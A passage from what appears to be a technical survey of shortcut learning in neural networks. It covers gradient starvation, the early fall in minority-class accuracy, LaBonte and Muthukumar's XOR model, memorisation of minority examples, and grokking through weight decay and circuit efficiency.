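The rare feature's weight grows only on examples that contain both features, and these have the smallest residuals because both features support the right answer. The common feature's weight therefore grows at least 1/φ times as fast. If the common feature's weight also starts at least 1/φ times as large, the rare feature's margin never exceeds φ times the common feature's.

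Suppose φ is 0.1 and training stops once the common feature alone gives the class a probability of 99%, a margin of 4.60. The rare feature alone then has a margin of at most 0.46, or a probability of 61%. If training continues until the common feature gives 99.99%, the limit for the rare feature rises to 72%. The rare feature could reach 99% only after the common feature's margin had passed 46, where the residuals are about 10⁻²⁰. No real training run would get that far, because margins grow roughly with the logarithm of training time.

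Tachet des Combes and colleagues also trained a standard network on photographs of cats and dogs, after making the dogs brighter and the cats darker. The network classified new photographs with the same changes perfectly, but scored only 43.2% on unaltered ones.

This is a clear case of suppression, but it involves no minority examples. Brightness gave the right label on every training photograph, so r was 1 and the shortcut never caused an error that learning the animals' shapes could have corrected.

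*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki and colleagues, 2020) formally defines one feature as starving another if making the first stronger reduces the trained network's response to the second. They proved that a stronger feature starves a weaker one when the learning of the two is slightly coupled and training uses the usual classification loss with an L2 penalty. The proof treats the network's output as linear in its weights, an approximation suited to very wide networks.

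Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two groups of points in a plane. When a straight line could separate the groups by a small gap, the network relied on horizontal position alone. Longer training, weight decay and a different optimiser did not change this. When they shifted the points slightly so that no straight line could separate the groups without errors, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. This suggests that starvation is most severe when the shortcut is perfect, and that a few exceptions can be enough to end it.

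If saturation holds back the core rule, preventing saturation should help the network learn that rule. Pezeshki and colleagues tested this with spectral decoupling, which penalises large outputs instead of large weights. In one test, the network had to tell blond hair from dark hair in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training images. The penalty raised accuracy in the worst group from 40.35% to 83.24%, while average accuracy fell from 94.61% to 91.64%. However, the researchers tuned the penalty separately for each class, which can also correct for unequal class sizes, so some of the gain may not come from reduced starvation.

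The penalty works without removing the shortcut. In a test with coloured digits, networks trained with and without the penalty both followed colour when it was the only cue. The network trained with the penalty was less confident about colour and had also learned the digits' shapes. When both cues were present, it usually answered by shape.

### The early fall in minority accuracy

Learning a shortcut can also make a network worse on minority examples than it was at the start of training. The best evidence comes from research on class imbalance, where one label is much rarer than another. In this setting, the shortcut is to always predict the common label, and the minority examples are those with the rare label.

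Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*, call this fall the minority initial drop. When they trained a network with 60 examples of one class for every example of the other, accuracy on the common class reached 100% within the first epoch, while accuracy on the rare class dropped to zero.

They also derived the condition for a drop. Each training step follows the sum of the two classes' gradients. Let C be the size of the common class's gradient divided by the size of the rare class's, and let α now be the angle between the two gradients. For small steps, the rare class's loss falls only if

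1 + C·cos α > 0.

Both losses fall if the two classes' gradients point in similar directions. If the gradients conflict, the larger one can increase the other class's loss. Early in training, the ratio of their norms, C, is roughly the imbalance ratio. At 60:1, the rare class's loss rises once the angle between the gradients exceeds about 91 degrees, just past perpendicular.

The same condition applies to the majority and minority examples of any shortcut. In the two-weight model from the first section, suppose that the shortcut feature is k times as strong in the input as the core feature and that both weights start at zero. The minority's loss rises on the first step if k² is greater than 1/(1 − 2λ). The shortcut feature must therefore be about 12% stronger than the core feature at λ = 0.1, and about 1% stronger at λ = 0.01.

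Francazi and colleagues then rescaled the two classes' gradients to the same length before adding them. With this change, each step lowers the rare class's loss unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions. The drop in the rare class's performance disappeared when each step used the whole training set, which is good evidence that the difference in gradient size causes it. Rescaling alone was not enough when each step used a small random batch. Such a batch contains few examples of the rare class, so the direction of their average gradient is noisy.

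*Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) gives an exact solution for linear networks, showing that they first learn the best output that ignores the input. With imbalanced classes, this output favours the common class. *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics* (2026) reports that, on most of its imbalanced datasets, accuracy on the rare class fell to 0% in the early epochs and later rose again. These results show that learning the minority examples is delayed but not permanently prevented.

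### The XOR model

LaBonte and Muthukumar give the most detailed theory of how a shortcut suppresses a core rule. Each input in their model is a list of d values, all +1 or −1. The core rule is XOR, or two-bit parity, so the label is +1 if the first two values differ and −1 if they are equal. The third value is the shortcut, which equals the label with probability 1 − λ. The other d − 3 values are random.

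The network has one hidden layer. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the inputs, replaces it with zero if it is negative, and multiplies the result by an output weight. Four neurons are enough for XOR, because they can compute half the difference between |x₁ − x₂| and |x₁ + x₂|. Training adjusts both layers. It uses new examples at every step, so the network cannot succeed by memorising.

LaBonte and Muthukumar divide each neuron's input weights into parts. The shortcut weight applies to the third value, and the signal is the combination of weights on the first two values that helps to compute XOR. Training then has three phases, where η is the learning rate:

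- Phase Ia lasts about √(log d / d)/η steps. The sign of each neuron's shortcut weight comes to match the sign of its output weight.
- Phase Ib lasts about (log log d)/η steps. The shortcut weights grow exponentially, and by the end the network's answer on almost every input is the third value.
- Phase II takes up most of the training. The shortcut weights keep growing, but more and more slowly, while the signal hardly grows.

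The signal can also grow exponentially in Phase I, when it is not yet suppressed. It falls behind because the shortcut gets a head start about √d times as large. Of the first three values, only the third predicts the label by itself.

The main theorem applies when λ is much smaller than 1/log d, so the minority share must shrink towards zero as the inputs get longer. After about (log d)/η steps, the network's accuracy tends to 1 on majority examples and to 0 on minority examples as d grows. An earlier proof showed that the same type of network learns XOR in about this many steps when there is no shortcut. The shortcut therefore prevents the network from learning the rule in a time that would otherwise be enough.

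### Why the signal stops growing

In Phase II, the signal grows at each step by at most about

η × e^(−γ) × (shortcut weight)² × (signal),

plus a very small term that does not depend on the signal's size. Here γ is the average size of the margins. It is proportional to the square of the shortcut weights, so the exponential factor falls much faster than the squared factor rises.

The shortcut slows learning of the signal in two ways. It shrinks the residuals on majority examples, which removes most of their gradient. It also controls when the neurons are active. A neuron can learn XOR only from inputs where the signal affects whether its weighted sum is positive. Once its shortcut weight is large, the third value determines the sign of that sum on nearly every input.

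Minority examples still have residuals close to 1, but their combined pull is only about λ. The proof ends when γ is around log log d. Majority residuals are then about 1/log d, still far above λ. The majority's pull is therefore larger than the minority's throughout the period the theorem covers. Chou and Hoang's account concerns a later stage, so the theorem does not contradict it.

### A constant minority share

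LaBonte and Muthukumar also consider a λ that stays constant as d grows. The change in a shortcut weight at each step is about

η × (shortcut weight) × (1 − λ − p),

where p is the probability that the network gives to the shortcut's label. Growth stops at p = 1 − λ, which is the balance point from the first section. LaBonte and Muthukumar expected the shortcut to overshoot this point and then shrink, which would weaken the suppression and allow the signal to grow.

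They ran simulations with 100 input values and 10 neurons. When λ was large enough, the shortcut weights first grew and then shrank, and several neurons started to learn XOR around step 500. In similar simulations with 50 neurons, the network eventually classified both groups perfectly at the larger values of λ, but it kept the shortcut in separate neurons from those that learned XOR. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) had reported a similar separation in *Complexity Matters*.

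### How fast the core rule can overtake the shortcut

LaBonte and Muthukumar estimate the delay with a simplified model of one neuron, which starts at the balance point with a small signal. The signal's growth rate is the product of two quantities. One is the total push towards the core rule, 2λ(1 − λ), as in the first section. The other is the square of the neuron's output weight. The model sets the output weight equal to the size of the shortcut weight, whose square is ln((1 − λ)/λ) at the balance point. The rate is therefore

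R(λ) = 2λ(1 − λ) · ln((1 − λ)/λ).

If the signal starts at size w, it overtakes the shortcut after a time of

ln(√(ln((1 − λ)/λ)) / w) / R(λ).

Time here is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The table gives the results for an initial signal of 0.01.

| λ | Total push, 2λ(1 − λ) | Squared output weight | R(λ) | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 6.91 | 0.014 | 404 |
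| 0.01 | 0.020 | 4.60 | 0.091 | 59 |
| 0.05 | 0.095 | 2.94 | 0.280 | 18.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.180 | 2.20 | 0.396 | 12.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.320 | 1.39 | 0.444 | 10.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.420 | 0.85 | 0.356 | 12.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | never |

At the simulations' learning rate of 0.05, the crossing takes about 250 steps when λ = 0.1 and about 1,180 when λ = 0.01. These counts exclude the time the network first needs to learn the shortcut.

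The rate peaks near λ = 0.18 and falls to zero at λ = 0.5. The zero is an artefact of the simplified model, which ties the output weight to the shortcut weight. On balanced data the shortcut carries no information, so both weights are zero at the balance point and the signal cannot grow. The curve therefore does not explain why Chou and Hoang's two-layer networks with two heads failed on balanced data, although it resembles their finding that these networks did well at a minority share of 0.1 and failed at 0.5.

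In the full network, the output weight depends on all of the neuron's input weights, including the signal, so it can grow without a shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulation confirms that the network learns XOR without one, and their formula excludes λ = 0.5. The same problem makes the estimates less reliable as λ approaches 0.5.

The simplified model also suggests a different order of events from the overshoot explanation. Without a signal, the shortcut weight approaches the balance point without overshooting it. The signal grows from there even though the shortcut has not shrunk, and this growth then pushes the shortcut weight down. The shortcut's shrinkage in the simulations may therefore partly result from learning XOR, as well as making that learning easier.

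LaBonte and Muthukumar assume that the signal grows in proportion to the combined residuals of both groups, and half of that growth at the balance point comes from the minority. They chose this growth rule to represent the minority's contribution and did not derive it for the full network, so the formula is not independent evidence that minority gradients build the core rule. Their analysis is also limited to two-layer networks with one shortcut and one core rule.

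### Majority-only solutions and the time needed to leave them

In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) study the delay without assuming a particular network or rule. They split the training loss into a large majority part and a small minority part, then compare the points where the gradient of the majority part is zero with those where the gradient of the whole loss is zero.

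Suppose the minority part of the loss has gradient and curvature of size at most ε, and the majority part has curvature of at least h near its solutions. If ε is small enough compared with h, each majority-only solution has exactly one full-data solution nearby, at most 4ε/h away. A small gradient step on the whole loss also reduces the majority's loss, except within about 2ε/h of a majority-only solution. Most of the training path therefore leads towards fitting the majority, and the final correction for the minority can happen in a very small region.

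In one experiment, Bachoc and colleagues first trained a ResNet-18 image network without the minority examples, which made up about 3% of the dataset. They then continued training on all of the data. The network took 469 epochs on average to reach the full-data solution, although its weights moved a distance of only 0.6% of their overall size.

They also prove a lower limit on this extra training. Reducing the distance to the full-data solution to a fraction k of its initial value takes at least ln(1/k)/Λ units of time, where Λ is the largest curvature of the loss.

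In a one-dimensional example, the majority part of the loss is x²/2 and the minority part is 0.01(x − c)²/2. The majority-only solution is 0 and the full-data solution is about 0.0099c. Starting from −2c with a learning rate of 0.01, gradient descent takes about 525 steps to reach the majority-only solution. It then takes about 450 more to cover 99% of the remaining distance to the full-data solution.

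This lower limit does not depend on how rare the minority is and would apply equally to closing any other small gap, so it does not prove that greater imbalance causes a longer delay. The experiments are more informative. Bachoc and colleagues removed most of the images of one class from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They recorded how many epochs training accuracy took to reach 90%, both overall and on the reduced class. The table gives the extra epochs the reduced class needed as a percentage of the number needed overall.

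| Network | Number of weights | 1% of class kept | 10% kept | 30% kept | 80% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 543,000 | 450% | 275% | 166% | 0% |
| ResNet-18 | 11 million | 292% | 164% | 113% | 0% |
| ResNet-101 | 42 million | 145% | 90% | 64% | 0% |

The delay was longer when the class was rarer and shorter in the larger networks. However, these figures are based on accuracy on training images, so a network that memorised the rare class would also count as having caught up.

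Another comparison tests whether learning the majority first slows learning of the minority. Bachoc and colleagues trained until accuracy on minority training examples passed 99%, which took about 140 epochs from a random start but 600 in a run that passed through a majority-only solution. Learning the majority first can therefore cause a long delay, though this comparison seems to rest on single runs.

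The theorem is hard to reconcile with a large late reorganisation, because it places the full-data solution close to the majority-only one. Its assumptions probably do not hold in the parity networks, where attention shifted from one number to all five. At a minority share of 0.1, the minority part of the loss is not negligible. Large networks also often have directions in which weight changes barely affect the loss, so h can be close to zero.

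### Delay without suppression

A core rule can also emerge late without any interference from the shortcut. *Bias in Motion* gives exact learning times for a linear classifier trained with a squared-error loss. If v is the strength of the shortcut feature and Δ is the variance of the data around each group's centre, the times are proportional to

- 1/(v + Δ) for the shortcut
- 1/Δ for the core rule.

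In one case, the shortcut gives the right label on 90% of the examples, with v = 16 and Δ = 0.1. The core rule then takes 161 times as long to learn as the shortcut. But v does not appear in the core rule's learning time, so a stronger shortcut is learned faster without slowing the learning of the core rule.

The difference from gradient starvation probably comes from the loss. A linear model trained with squared error can learn unrelated directions independently, whereas with the usual classification loss, progress along one direction reduces the residuals that drive learning along the others. A two-phase accuracy curve is therefore weak evidence for suppression, as it was for saturation.

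*Bias in Motion* also covers two groups with slightly different core rules, which one linear classifier cannot fit perfectly. The group on which the classifier does better can change twice during training:

- At first, the classifier does better on the group that is larger and less varied, if most of that group's examples have the same label.
- It then learns faster on the group with the higher variance.
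- In the end, it favours the group for which (share of the data) × (standard deviation) is larger.

In one example, the first group makes up 75% of the data and has a variance of 0.1, while the second makes up 25% and has a variance of 0.5. The classifier favours the first group, then the second, and then the first again. It favours the first group at the end, even though that group's examples vary less, because the group's share of the data multiplied by its standard deviation is 0.24, compared with 0.18 for the second group.

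Experiments with two-layer networks gave similar results. When the task was to detect rotated handwritten digits, the groups' ranking reversed once or twice, depending on their brightness, size and balance of labels. On CIFAR-10, changing the groups' relative sizes barely affected the learning curves until late in training. A group's accuracy can therefore change late because its share of the data has started to affect learning, even if no new circuit has formed.

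### Conditions for late learning

If the shortcut is right on every training example, there is no error that only the core rule can correct, and longer training may have almost no effect. If it fails on a small share of them, the outcome depends on how long training lasts. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simplified model, a signal that starts at about 1/√d overtakes the shortcut after a time of roughly

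(ln d) / (4λ ln(1/λ)).

For a constant λ, the crossing time is a fixed multiple of ln d, the same order as the training time in the theorem. If λ shrinks towards zero as d grows, the crossing takes much longer than the training the theorem covers. The theorem is therefore compatible with the network learning the core rule much later, but nobody has proved that the full network would do so.

Suppression explains well the results for Chou and Hoang's one-layer, one-head networks, which did best on the main task when the data were balanced and there was no useful shortcut. Their two-layer, two-head networks showed the opposite trend, which suppression does not explain. If the shortcut were only an obstacle, removing it should have helped these networks too.

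## The view that minority examples are memorised

When a shortcut suppresses learning of the core rule, the minority examples still have large errors, so the network can still learn the rule from them later. But a large network can also remove these errors by memorising details that no other example shares, such as the exact pattern of leaves behind one bird. The minority's loss and gradient then fall to zero before the network has learned the core rule.

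Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, tested this account by training a classifier on two versions of the same task. Each input had a core feature that always matched the label and a stronger shortcut feature that matched it on 90% of training examples. In one version, each input also contained random values unique to it.

Without the random values, the classifier learned the shortcut first and then moved to the core feature, and it classified new minority examples correctly. With them, it also learned the shortcut first, but then used the random values to fit the minority examples one by one. Its training loss reached zero, but it failed on new minority examples.

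The minority share and the shortcut were the same in both versions. What the network learns next therefore depends both on its large errors on minority examples and on whether it has an easier way to remove those errors. Bayat and colleagues prove a matching result for linear models with a large training set and almost no weight decay. If each input has enough random values and the shortcut is strong enough, the model fits every training example, but its predictions on new inputs almost always follow the shortcut.

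### Why memorising a few examples can be cheaper

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, explain the choice by counting the examples that the network must memorise under each rule. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 examples in a training set are minority examples, and that the network can always read the shortcut feature correctly. The core feature is harder to read, perhaps because some birds are partly hidden, and gives the wrong answer on 10% of examples.

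A network that uses the shortcut must memorise the 50 minority examples, while one that uses the core feature must memorise about 100 examples from both groups. The shortcut therefore requires less memorisation, although it fails on every new minority example. With 200 minority examples, the core feature would require less.

Memorising an example requires larger weights. In the linear model that Sagawa and colleagues analyse, the random details of different examples barely overlap, so each memorised example adds a similar amount to the sum of squared weights. They prove that this sum grows only with the number of minority examples for at least one solution based on the shortcut, but grows with the size of the whole training set for every solution that ignores the shortcut.

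Small weights matter even without weight decay. Soudry and colleagues showed that gradient descent on a linear model slowly approaches the direction that maximises the smallest margin for a given weight size. The smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1 point in this same direction.

### A linear model with a perfect core feature

The counting argument depends on the core feature sometimes being misleading. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show that a model can rely more on the shortcut than on the core feature even when the core feature predicts the label perfectly.

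Puli and colleagues trained a linear model on 1,000 examples for 50,000 epochs. Each input had 300 values. One was the label itself, as +1 or −1, so a single weight would have been enough to solve the task. Another was the shortcut, which matched the label on 90% of training examples and was ten times as large. The other 298 were random noise. They then tested the model on data where the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time.

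The model classified every training example correctly, and its training loss fell to around 10⁻⁹. On test data, it was about 90% accurate on majority examples but only about 30% accurate on minority examples, which Puli and colleagues call the leftover group. The model had fewer weights than training examples, so this failure does not require an unusually large model.

The preference for large margins can produce this result. Let d be the number of input values, k the number of minority examples and B the size of the shortcut feature. A model that uses only the core feature needs a weight of 1 to give every example a margin of 1, so its sum of squared weights is 1.

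A model that uses only the shortcut needs a weight of just 1/B to give majority examples a margin of 1. Minority examples then have a margin of −1, so memorisation must add 2 to each. The noise values of one example have a total squared size of about d, so this costs about 4/d per example. If the overlap between the noise of different examples is ignored, the sum of squared weights is roughly

1/B² + 4k/d.

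With B = 10, d = 300 and k = 10, this is 0.14, so using the shortcut and memorising the minority examples takes much smaller weights than using the core feature. Puli and colleagues prove more generally that, with a strong shortcut, a small minority and enough noise values, the solution with the largest margins depends more on the shortcut than on the core feature. Its accuracy on new minority examples is then at most 50%.

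However, their experiment had about 100 minority examples. The same estimate is then 1.34, which means that the core feature should be cheaper in the long run. The speed of memorisation may explain why the model still failed. At the balance point described in the first section, learning the core feature raises each minority example's margin at a rate of 0.18. The example's own noise raises it at a rate of about

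(residual) × d / (number of training examples) = 0.9 × 300 / 1,000 = 0.27.

By these rough estimates, memorisation is faster when d is more than twice k, but it needs a smaller weight norm only when d is more than about four times k. The experiment falls between these two thresholds. Because the direction of the weights settles so slowly, 50,000 epochs may not have been enough to undo the early memorisation.

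Puli and colleagues also tested loss functions that discourage very large margins, so that margins become more equal across examples. When there are fewer weights than examples in this task, the only linear model with equal margins on every training example is the one that uses the core feature alone. On real datasets, the four loss functions they tried raised worst-group test accuracy:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Range over the four loss functions |
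|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 70.8% | 75.9–80.5% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 72.8% | 79.4–82.8% |
| CivilComments (toxic online comments) | 60.1% | 67.8–69.9% |

These are averages over only two runs, and Puli and colleagues chose the settings using validation images and comments whose groups were known. One of the four losses is spectral decoupling, which *Gradient Starvation* presents as a way to prevent saturation, but Puli and colleagues attribute its success to more equal margins. The improvement from this penalty therefore cannot show whether suppression or memorisation caused the original failure.

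### Neurons that fit minority examples

You, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, looked for memorisation inside a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds. Their "neurons" in this network are channels, each of which applies one learned filter across an image. They selected neurons in two ways:

- By gradient: they computed the loss on each group of training images and chose the neurons with the largest gradient for that group.
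- By weight size: they chose the neurons with the largest weights, regardless of group.

They set the top one, two or three neurons to zero and measured the change in accuracy. When they selected neurons by gradient, accuracy changed by up to 11.96 percentage points in the minority groups but by no more than 2.15 in the majority groups. The table gives the size of the change, in percentage points, when they selected neurons by weight magnitude.

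| Group | Training accuracy before | Test accuracy before | Training change (1 / 2 / 3 neurons) | Test change (1 / 2 / 3 neurons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 97.3% | 97.0% | 1.0 / 0.6 / 0.9 | 0.9 / 1.5 / 1.8 |
| Landbird on water (minority) | 47.8% | 35.7% | 4.9 / 3.1 / 1.6 | 0.9 / 2.5 / 2.2 |
| Waterbird on land (minority) | 69.6% | 57.0% | 3.6 / 7.2 / 10.7 | 1.3 / 0.3 / 0.3 |
| Waterbird on water | 97.6% | 96.3% | 0.4 / 0.2 / 0.3 | 0.2 / 0.6 / 0.2 |

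The network is less certain about minority images, so almost any damage could change more of its answers on them. Comparing training images with test images helps distinguish this effect from memorisation, because removing neurons that hold memorised details should affect training images more. The results for waterbirds on land fit this prediction well, but those for landbirds on water do not when two or three neurons are removed. The waterbird result also rests on few images, since a change of 10.7 points in a group of 56 is about six images.

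You and colleagues then replaced the weights of the selected neurons with small random values. Accuracy changed by about 2 to 12 points in the minority groups and by at most 2.6 in the majority groups. Adding small random noise to the existing weights had a much weaker effect. On CelebA, removing one neuron changed training accuracy by 10.2 points for the minority group and by 0.3 to 4.9 points for the other three. When they examined one layer at a time, they found the most sensitive neurons spread over several early layers, not only in the last few.

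The network had memorised only part of the minority. It misclassified more than half of the landbirds on water even in the training set, so the minority's loss was far from zero. This is partly because You and colleagues kept the version of the network with the best worst-group validation accuracy, not the one that fitted the training set most closely. Their experiment therefore shows that a few neurons matter more for minority images, but it is not an example of a network whose minority gradient has vanished.

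They also tried to reduce memorisation through further training. At the start of each epoch, they made a copy of the network without the 0.01% of neurons that had the largest gradients or weights. They then trained the full network to represent each image similarly to the copy, while still learning the labels. Worst-group test accuracy rose in every case.

| Network and dataset | Ordinary training | Neurons chosen by gradient | Neurons chosen by weight size |
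|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 64.0% | 77.3% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-50, CelebA | 47.0% | 57.8% | 55.6% |
| ViT-Small (a transformer for images), Waterbirds | 52.7% | 69.6% | 76.5% |
| ViT-Small, CelebA | 47.2% | 56.7% | 52.8% |

These gains are consistent with the memorisation account, but besides changing the selected neurons, the method adds an objective for matching representations and uses squared error for the labels. When You and colleagues used the usual classification loss instead, the gain on Waterbirds fell from 16.9 to 7.3 points.

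### Does a larger network memorise more?

A larger network can memorise more, so this account suggests that size could harm accuracy on minority examples. Sagawa and colleagues found this effect when they gave small groups extra weight in the loss. On CelebA, the smallest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6%. As the network became wider, its training error fell to zero while its worst-group test error rose above 60%. On Waterbirds, they varied the number of random features available to a linear classifier. Worst-group error was lowest with 90 features, at 26.6%, but was at least 42.4% once the classifier had enough features to fit every training image.

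In simulated data, the conditions could be changed separately. Larger models no longer did worse on the worst group when the majority and minority were the same size, or when noise replaced the shortcut feature. Both results agree with the counting argument.

The argument predicts that removing most majority examples should also help, because using the core feature then requires less memorisation. Sagawa and colleagues trained a large network on a balanced 3.4% of CelebA, and its worst-group error was 15.1%, lower than that of the small network trained on all of the data.

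Later results limit the claim about size. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) tested ordinary training, without extra weight on small groups. Across BERT and several types of image network, larger models did no worse on the worst group. Larger pretrained models did better on Waterbirds and MNLI, while models trained from scratch showed no clear change with size. On Waterbirds, a pretrained ResNet-152 had a worst-group error about 18% lower than a pretrained ResNet-18.

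These results do not directly contradict the earlier ones, because Sagawa and colleagues had also found that ordinary training gave poor worst-group accuracy at every size. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) likewise notes that the harmful effect of size applied to reweighted training. Larger pretrained models may do better because their core features are better. If a network can already recognise birds well, it can classify more examples by their core features and has fewer left to memorise.

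### When memorisation improves accuracy

Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that memorisation is necessary for good accuracy when data has a long tail, meaning that many rare types of example together make up a substantial share of the data.

He measures how far a network has memorised a label by comparing two probabilities:

memorisation = P(correct after training with the example) − P(correct after training without it).

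If a network has a 95% chance of predicting an example's label correctly when trained with that example and a 15% chance when trained without it, the memorisation score is 0.80. The label is memorised in this sense because the network could not reliably predict it from the rest of the training set.

Suppose a training set of n examples contains a single photograph of an unusual kind of bird. This kind may be so rare that it will never appear again, or it may make up about 1/n of all data. One photograph is not enough to determine which. If the network ignores all such photographs, it will make avoidable errors on the kinds that do appear again. To avoid these errors, it must memorise every such photograph, including some that turn out to be useless.

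Feldman considers a distribution with 50,000 types, where the frequency of each type is inversely proportional to its rank. In a sample of 50,000 examples, about 17% are the only example of their type. Feldman calculates that an algorithm that does not fit these examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than the best possible algorithm.

This argument applies when the label cannot be inferred from the rest of the data. That is not generally true of minority examples, because the core rule gives their labels and the network can learn that rule from majority examples too. A network that has learned to recognise waterbirds on water does not need to memorise a waterbird on land. The argument is more relevant to Waterbirds images of unusual species, for which the network may have no rule that works better than memorising.

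*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cautions that it is unclear how far such proofs apply to typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorisation can also help networks handle new examples, by letting them combine rare features they have memorised.

### Telling rare examples from mislabelled ones

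A network may learn both rare and mislabelled examples late, but memorising a rare example can improve its accuracy on similar cases, while memorising a wrong label usually does not. In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) separate the two by how soon a network forgets them. They train a network on one half of a dataset until it fits that half, then continue training on the other half alone. They record when the network permanently stops giving each example from the first half its training label.

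Networks forgot mislabelled examples quickly and rare examples slowly, and usually did not forget examples that were merely complex. On CIFAR-10 with 10% of labels changed, ranking by forgetting time placed a mislabelled example as more suspicious than a correctly labelled one 93.8% of the time, compared with 74.0% for ranking by the time taken to first learn the example. Forgetting time was not the best measure in every test. In this one, the network's average confidence during the first round of training reached 94.7%.

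Maini and colleagues varied the number of images in different subgroups of CIFAR-100. Learning time depended strongly on subgroup size but forgetting time hardly did, so the two measures are complementary. Removing the examples learned last also reduced test accuracy more than removing random ones, which supports Feldman's view that many of these examples are useful.

The difference in forgetting comes from how examples affect each other. A mislabelled picture of a horse resembles many correctly labelled horses in the second half, and training on them reverses the memorised answer. A rare example resembles little in the second half, so training on that half is less likely to change the network's answer.

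Minority examples can behave more like mislabelled ones. Maini and colleagues trained a network to tell horses from aeroplanes, using one half of the data and then the other. The first images it forgot from the first half included horses against the sky and aeroplanes on green backgrounds. If the network relies on background, training on more aeroplanes in the sky will overwrite its memorised answer for a horse in the sky. If it had learned the shape of a horse, this training should have affected that answer much less. The evidence is limited because the researchers inspected the earliest forgotten images but did not count how many belonged to each group. Forgetting time also depends on the learning rate, and with a very low rate a large network can learn the second half without forgetting the first.

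### Training accuracy and held-out accuracy

The clearest sign of memorisation is that accuracy rises on minority training examples but not on held-out minority examples. Both would rise if the network had learned the core rule, and both would stay low if the shortcut had only suppressed that rule. Held-out minority examples, such as those Chou and Hoang use, can also keep large gradients after the network has memorised the minority training examples.

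A small rise in held-out accuracy above the shortcut's 0% does not rule out memorisation. In the linear model of Puli and colleagues, the weights that memorise training examples also add random variation to the output on new ones. This makes some answers correct by chance and can move accuracy from 0% towards 50%, even if the model has not learned the core feature. Their result of about 30% is therefore compatible with heavy reliance on the shortcut.

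The long Waterbirds run described in the first section is mixed evidence for this view, because worst-group accuracy rose on both training and test images, but much less on the test images. Chou and Hoang defined success for their parity networks by accuracy on held-out minority sequences, so memorisation cannot explain the networks that succeeded.

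## The view that weight decay drives the late change

Once a network has memorised its minority examples, the loss has almost no gradient left, but weight decay still shrinks the weights. On this view, the shrinking causes the late change, because it favours whichever circuit gives the same outputs with smaller weights. If that circuit computes the core rule, the network can move to it even when no examples are misclassified.

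### Grokking in modular addition

The main evidence comes from tasks with no shortcut and no minority group. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first described grokking on such tasks. One is modular addition, where the answer is the remainder when a + b is divided by a fixed number P. With P = 113, the answer for 100 and 50 is 37. Researchers train a network on some of the P² possible pairs and test it on the rest. Its test accuracy rises to nearly 100% only long after it has fitted the training pairs.

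In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on half of the 9,409 pairs for P = 97. Over ten runs, the model took an average of 840 steps to reach 99% accuracy on the training pairs and 1,840 steps to reach it on the held-out pairs. The gap is far longer in other settings.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a network computes in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. It represents each number a as an angle, 2πka/P, for a few whole-number frequencies k. Trigonometric identities then give the sine and cosine of the combined angle for a + b. A full turn of the circle returns to the start, so the network doesn't need a separate step to find the remainder. It scores each possible answer c by

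cos(2πk(a + b − c)/P),

which is largest when c is the right answer. A single frequency barely separates the right answer from its neighbours. With k = 1 and P = 113, the right answer scores 1 and the numbers on either side of it score 0.998. Adding the scores from several frequencies widens the gap.

Nanda and colleagues divided training into three phases. In the first, the network memorises the training pairs. In the second, the trigonometric circuit forms while test accuracy is still low. In the third, which they call cleanup, weight decay removes the memorised components and test accuracy jumps. The jump therefore comes well after the network has begun to learn the rule.

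### Circuit efficiency

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) explain in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* why the network stops using a memorised solution that already gives the right answers. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large outputs from small weights.

Weight decay adds a penalty on weight size to the classification loss. Larger weights make correct answers more confident, which lowers the classification loss but raises the penalty. An efficient circuit produces more confidence than a less efficient one for the same penalty. Gradient descent can therefore keep reducing the total loss by strengthening the efficient circuit and weakening the less efficient one, even when every training answer is already correct.

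This explanation still needs a loss gradient. Weight decay keeps the outputs from growing without limit, so every example keeps a small residual, and these residuals strengthen the efficient circuit. Unlike in the saturation hypothesis, the residuals can come from all examples.

Varma and colleagues argue that three conditions are enough to produce grokking:

- One circuit memorises the training set and another generalises, and both fit the training data.
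- The generalising circuit is more efficient.
- The generalising circuit is slower to learn.

They tested this in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, a generalising one that was right on all examples and a memorising one that was right only on training examples. Training adjusted only the strength of each table. When all three conditions held, the generalising table's strength began to grow substantially around step 2,500, and it replaced the memorising table. When the researchers made the generalising table less efficient, test loss never fell. When both tables were equally fast to learn, test loss fell immediately.

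Varma and colleagues use the simulation to show that the conditions are sufficient, but they assume that generalising circuits develop more slowly than memorising ones. They leave open why this happens in real networks.

Their analysis also allows for two end states. Suppose the memorising circuit needs twice the weight norm (the square root of the sum of squared weights) of the generalising circuit to produce the same output. If outputs grow in proportion to the weights, the penalty for a fixed total output is smallest when the generalising circuit produces 80% of it and the memorising circuit produces the rest. If outputs grow with the square of the weights or faster, as they can in networks with several layers, the penalty is smallest when the generalising circuit produces all of the output.

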